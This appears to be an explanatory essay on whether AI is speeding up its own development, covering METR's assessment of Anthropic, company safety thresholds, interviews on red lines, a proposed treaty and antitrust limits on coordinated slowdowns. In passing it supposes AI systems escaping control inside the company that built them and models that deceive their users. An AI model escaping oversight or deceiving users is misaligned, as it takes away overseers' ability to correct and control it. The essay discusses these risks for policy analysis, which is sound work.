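Even a gradual speed-up in AI research could be dangerous. If each model helps its developer finish the next one sooner, regulators, outside testers and the company's own safety staff have less time to examine each model. A company can also use a model internally long before releasing it. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the unreleased model may be helping to build the next one while outsiders are still studying an older one.

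The harms people fear from automated AI research are indirect, unlike those of an escaped virus. Automation could hasten other dangers, such as AI-designed weapons or systems that nobody can control, and give the first company to achieve it a lead that rivals and governments could not close.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

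That conclusion rests partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
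| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That worry is reasonable if acceleration is the danger, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer there.

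In October 2026, by contrast, Google reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google's index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

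On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, so he may have meant something much weaker than Good meant. The October measurement is better evidence than an interview remark, but it could already be out of date.

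Both findings could be correct, since the companies have different models and may use them differently. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison.

### How a small speed-up can hide a large one

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in the speed of research work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument starts from the fact that models improve through both extra computing power and better methods. Suppose computing power supplied a third of the old growth and is still growing at the same rate. Better methods must then arrive 2.5 times as fast to double the total:

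(2 − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 2.5

If computing power supplied half the old growth, they must arrive three times as fast.

Researchers find better methods by having ideas and testing them, and the tests need computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally. Under that assumption, making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. She raises her rough estimate to ten times because discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones.

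In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's result depends heavily on her assumptions. But if she is roughly right, a limit on the overall speed of progress would take effect only after AI had taken over much of the work.

### Twenty-five researchers on red lines

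For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers what they expected and whether red lines would help. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025, before these measurements existed. The participants included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford.

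| Affiliation | Participants |
|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | 7 |
| Formerly at leading AI companies | 4 |
| Universities | 9 |
| Other companies | 3 |
| Non-profits | 2 |

Seven participants came from a search for papers on self-improving AI and related subjects, including papers critical of the idea. Eight came from conference workshops. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts made in a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the study. Field and colleagues asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, but their recruitment method probably still favoured people who already took the subject seriously.

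Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched sceptics' predictions fail. Sceptics replied that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need investors.

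The participants were split on red lines, and even supporters saw practical problems. Field and colleagues describe three:

- **Specification.** A precise limit, such as a score on a test, can drift away from the risk it is meant to represent, while "autonomous self-improvement" is too vague to measure.
- **Verification and enforcement.** One company researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.
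- **Timing and competition.** A limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would be useless when people needed it.

A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule will give the wrong answer in some cases that an expert would get right, but a company will find it harder to argue for an exception to the rule than to persuade an expert.

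The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" if someone crosses it. This is closer to a capability threshold than to a ban, so participants who supported red lines did not necessarily want to forbid anything. The charts also sort the answers fairly roughly. One researcher devised the categories, and Anthropic's model Claude used the transcripts to classify each participant's position.

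Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. They suggested that companies report how much of their AI research they have automated and how they use unreleased models. METR's work at Anthropic a year later was an early trial of this approach. It gave the public a useful conclusion sooner than Anthropic might have, but the redactions show that a company can disclose a result while hiding most of the reasons for it.

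### A precise limit can miss the danger

A nonprofit forecaster in the study explained the specification problem most clearly: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the fear of an intelligence explosion. Regulators could try several concrete limits, each with its own weakness:

| Possible limit | What an inspector could check | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Company software records | Google's AI wrote most of its production code without a significant speed-up |
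| Speed of progress | Test scores over time | The result depends on the tests and the starting period |
| Computing power used in training | Data centre records | Better methods achieve more with the same computing power |
| Research without human approval | Approval logs | People may approve work they have not understood |

A limit of twice the old speed is imprecise, because METR's figures for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the same index. Anthropic could lower its figure by choosing harder tests or a faster starting period, without making its research safer. It could also exceed the limit because a rival had hired away its staff for a year and slowed its research during the starting period.

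Tests also stop measuring progress once models can solve nearly every task in them. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could no longer say with confidence how capable it was. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Most tests also use self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check, whereas choosing which experiment to run requires judgement. Fifteen of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part for AI. A test could therefore show large gains while people still made the important decisions, or fail to detect when AI began to make them.

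Britain's 14-day rule also uses a number in place of a harder judgement. It works because embryos develop at a fairly predictable rate, so they reach much the same stage by day 14 in every laboratory. A doubling of research speed, however, could mean quite different things at two AI companies. A better rule might have independent experts interpret several measurements together, as METR did. That would track the danger more closely, but the company and its critics could then dispute the experts' judgement, and a red line is supposed to prevent such disputes.

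### What the companies have promised

AI companies have written their own thresholds for automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in their 2025 versions, each have two levels:

| Level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
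| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automated, for example producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a review of the safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security and a review of the safety case |

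Only OpenAI's upper level requires a halt. The other responses mostly protect the model from theft or require the company to argue that using it is safe, so the research can continue.

The companies also judge themselves. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind relies on internal governance bodies. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the post McCandlish held in 2026. These people understand the models better than any regulator does, but if they stopped, their companies would fall behind competitors.

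OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax some safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. This may be realistic, but it means the least careful developer can influence everyone's limits.

### How Anthropic met its own threshold

According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold in the policy it adopted in July 2026 if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly be due to AI, rather than something else such as faster growth in computing power.

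In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Anthropic's next report, in August, rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the cybersecurity writer Brinsa, noted that the company was less sure than before because its models had become too capable for its best tests. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, described it as plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

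METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July had been low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, so its main criticism was that the public report understated the acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "about 2" would have given readers a more accurate impression than "not yet".

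That same week, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended share-offering document that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

Allowing expectations to count is sensible, because waiting for proof would give people less time to prepare. It also let Anthropic announce the change without agreeing that it had already crossed the threshold in July. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic had crossed it by the time of the assessment. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the redacted evidence, and they are even less able to check the company's forecast.

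The announcement changed the company's formal status and gave investors and legislators a clear warning, but it did not stop the work. Anthropic's reported pause in code-breaking research that autumn was separate. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had predicted that if a model crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way, the laboratory would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic did at least declare the crossing. Mowshowitz would rather companies honoured thresholds even when they thought a particular case should not count, since a company that drops a commitment whenever it feels safe does little to reassure anyone else.

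### A treaty and a leaked bill

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, wants governments to take this decision away from companies. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which developers must notify the European Commission. They would also track AI chips and check how people use them.

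The treaty would also prohibit some research, including work that advances towards AI with general human-level ability or makes compliance harder to verify. This prohibition supports the limit on computing power, because a training method ten times as efficient would let a developer train a much more capable model without exceeding that limit. An automated researcher might find such methods quickly.

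Research is harder for inspectors to monitor than the chips in a data centre. Some of the forbidden research would need only a small computer, and officials would have to decide, for example, whether a paper on making hospital software run faster also helped to build more powerful AI. American officials face a similar problem with dangerous virus research, although they can usually tell which organism a laboratory is using. Controlling large clusters of chips seems more practical, since researchers eventually need them to find out whether an idea works at scale. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty and that technical progress could make it less effective.

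Anthropic's own proposal was far milder. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

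Requiring a court's approval would protect companies from officials who wanted to punish them or who misunderstood the technology. But "imminent" is a poor test for automated research. A model that speeds up its developer's work may be harmless itself and still help produce a dangerous one three generations later. By the time a government could prove that a catastrophe was near, the earlier models would already have helped produce the dangerous one. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that legislators would first have to define AI-driven self-improvement.

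### Can companies agree to slow down?

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down. His first concern, Brinsa reports, was that their models were doing more and more of the work of building new models. A company that slows down alone falls behind, so an agreement with its rivals would make restraint easier. But such an agreement could be illegal, because American competition law generally allows a company to produce less on its own, while agreements between rivals to do so are suspect.

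On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers accused the companies' leaders of forming an illegal agreement through their public support for a slowdown. That support is weak evidence of an agreement, since the leaders may share a concern. A signed agreement to delay a model would be much easier to challenge in court.

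Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Both could be right, because companies can share information about a dangerous flaw without agreeing on when to release their products. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Clear guidance would help with safety tests, but a joint halt to research would carry much less legal risk if a government ordered it.

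### What early limits would cost

A limit on automated research would also stop work that most people want. An AI agent that can run experiments on a new model might be used to make that model more powerful, to test whether it deceives its users, or to analyse data for a new medicine. If companies could not use such agents for safety research while their models kept improving by other means, the limit might leave people less safe. MIRI's treaty would preserve current uses of AI, so a hospital could keep its existing software but might not get better versions.

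One company researcher told Field and colleagues that a threshold set now might turn out not to be "that big of a deal" when AI reached it, and that banning further progress could do active harm. Anthropic's experience partly supports this, since METR considered the catastrophic risk low even though the company may already have crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is much more alarmed by the same assessment. He thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and would probably go very badly. If he is right, delaying useful research would do little harm by comparison.

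A narrower limit would avoid some of these drawbacks. For example, a government could allow AI to suggest and test improvements but require people outside the project to review the evidence before an AI system directs the training of a more capable successor. This would not affect medical research, and safety researchers could still use automated agents. It would somewhat slow the company developing the AI, and the reviewers would need enough time and access to disagree with the company.

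Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put more effort into preparing society. They expect AI to be transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. In their view, how quickly people and organisations change will largely determine how quickly AI affects the world. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. METR's evidence is consistent with this, because it is strongest for well-specified tasks.

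They therefore favour institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better protection for hospitals and power companies would be valuable whether AI research doubled in speed or stalled, and it would not require a definition of self-improvement. But such protection takes years to put in place, as the slow replacement of old encryption shows. It would help least against a system that escaped control inside the company that built it, which is the danger a limit on automated research is mainly meant to prevent.
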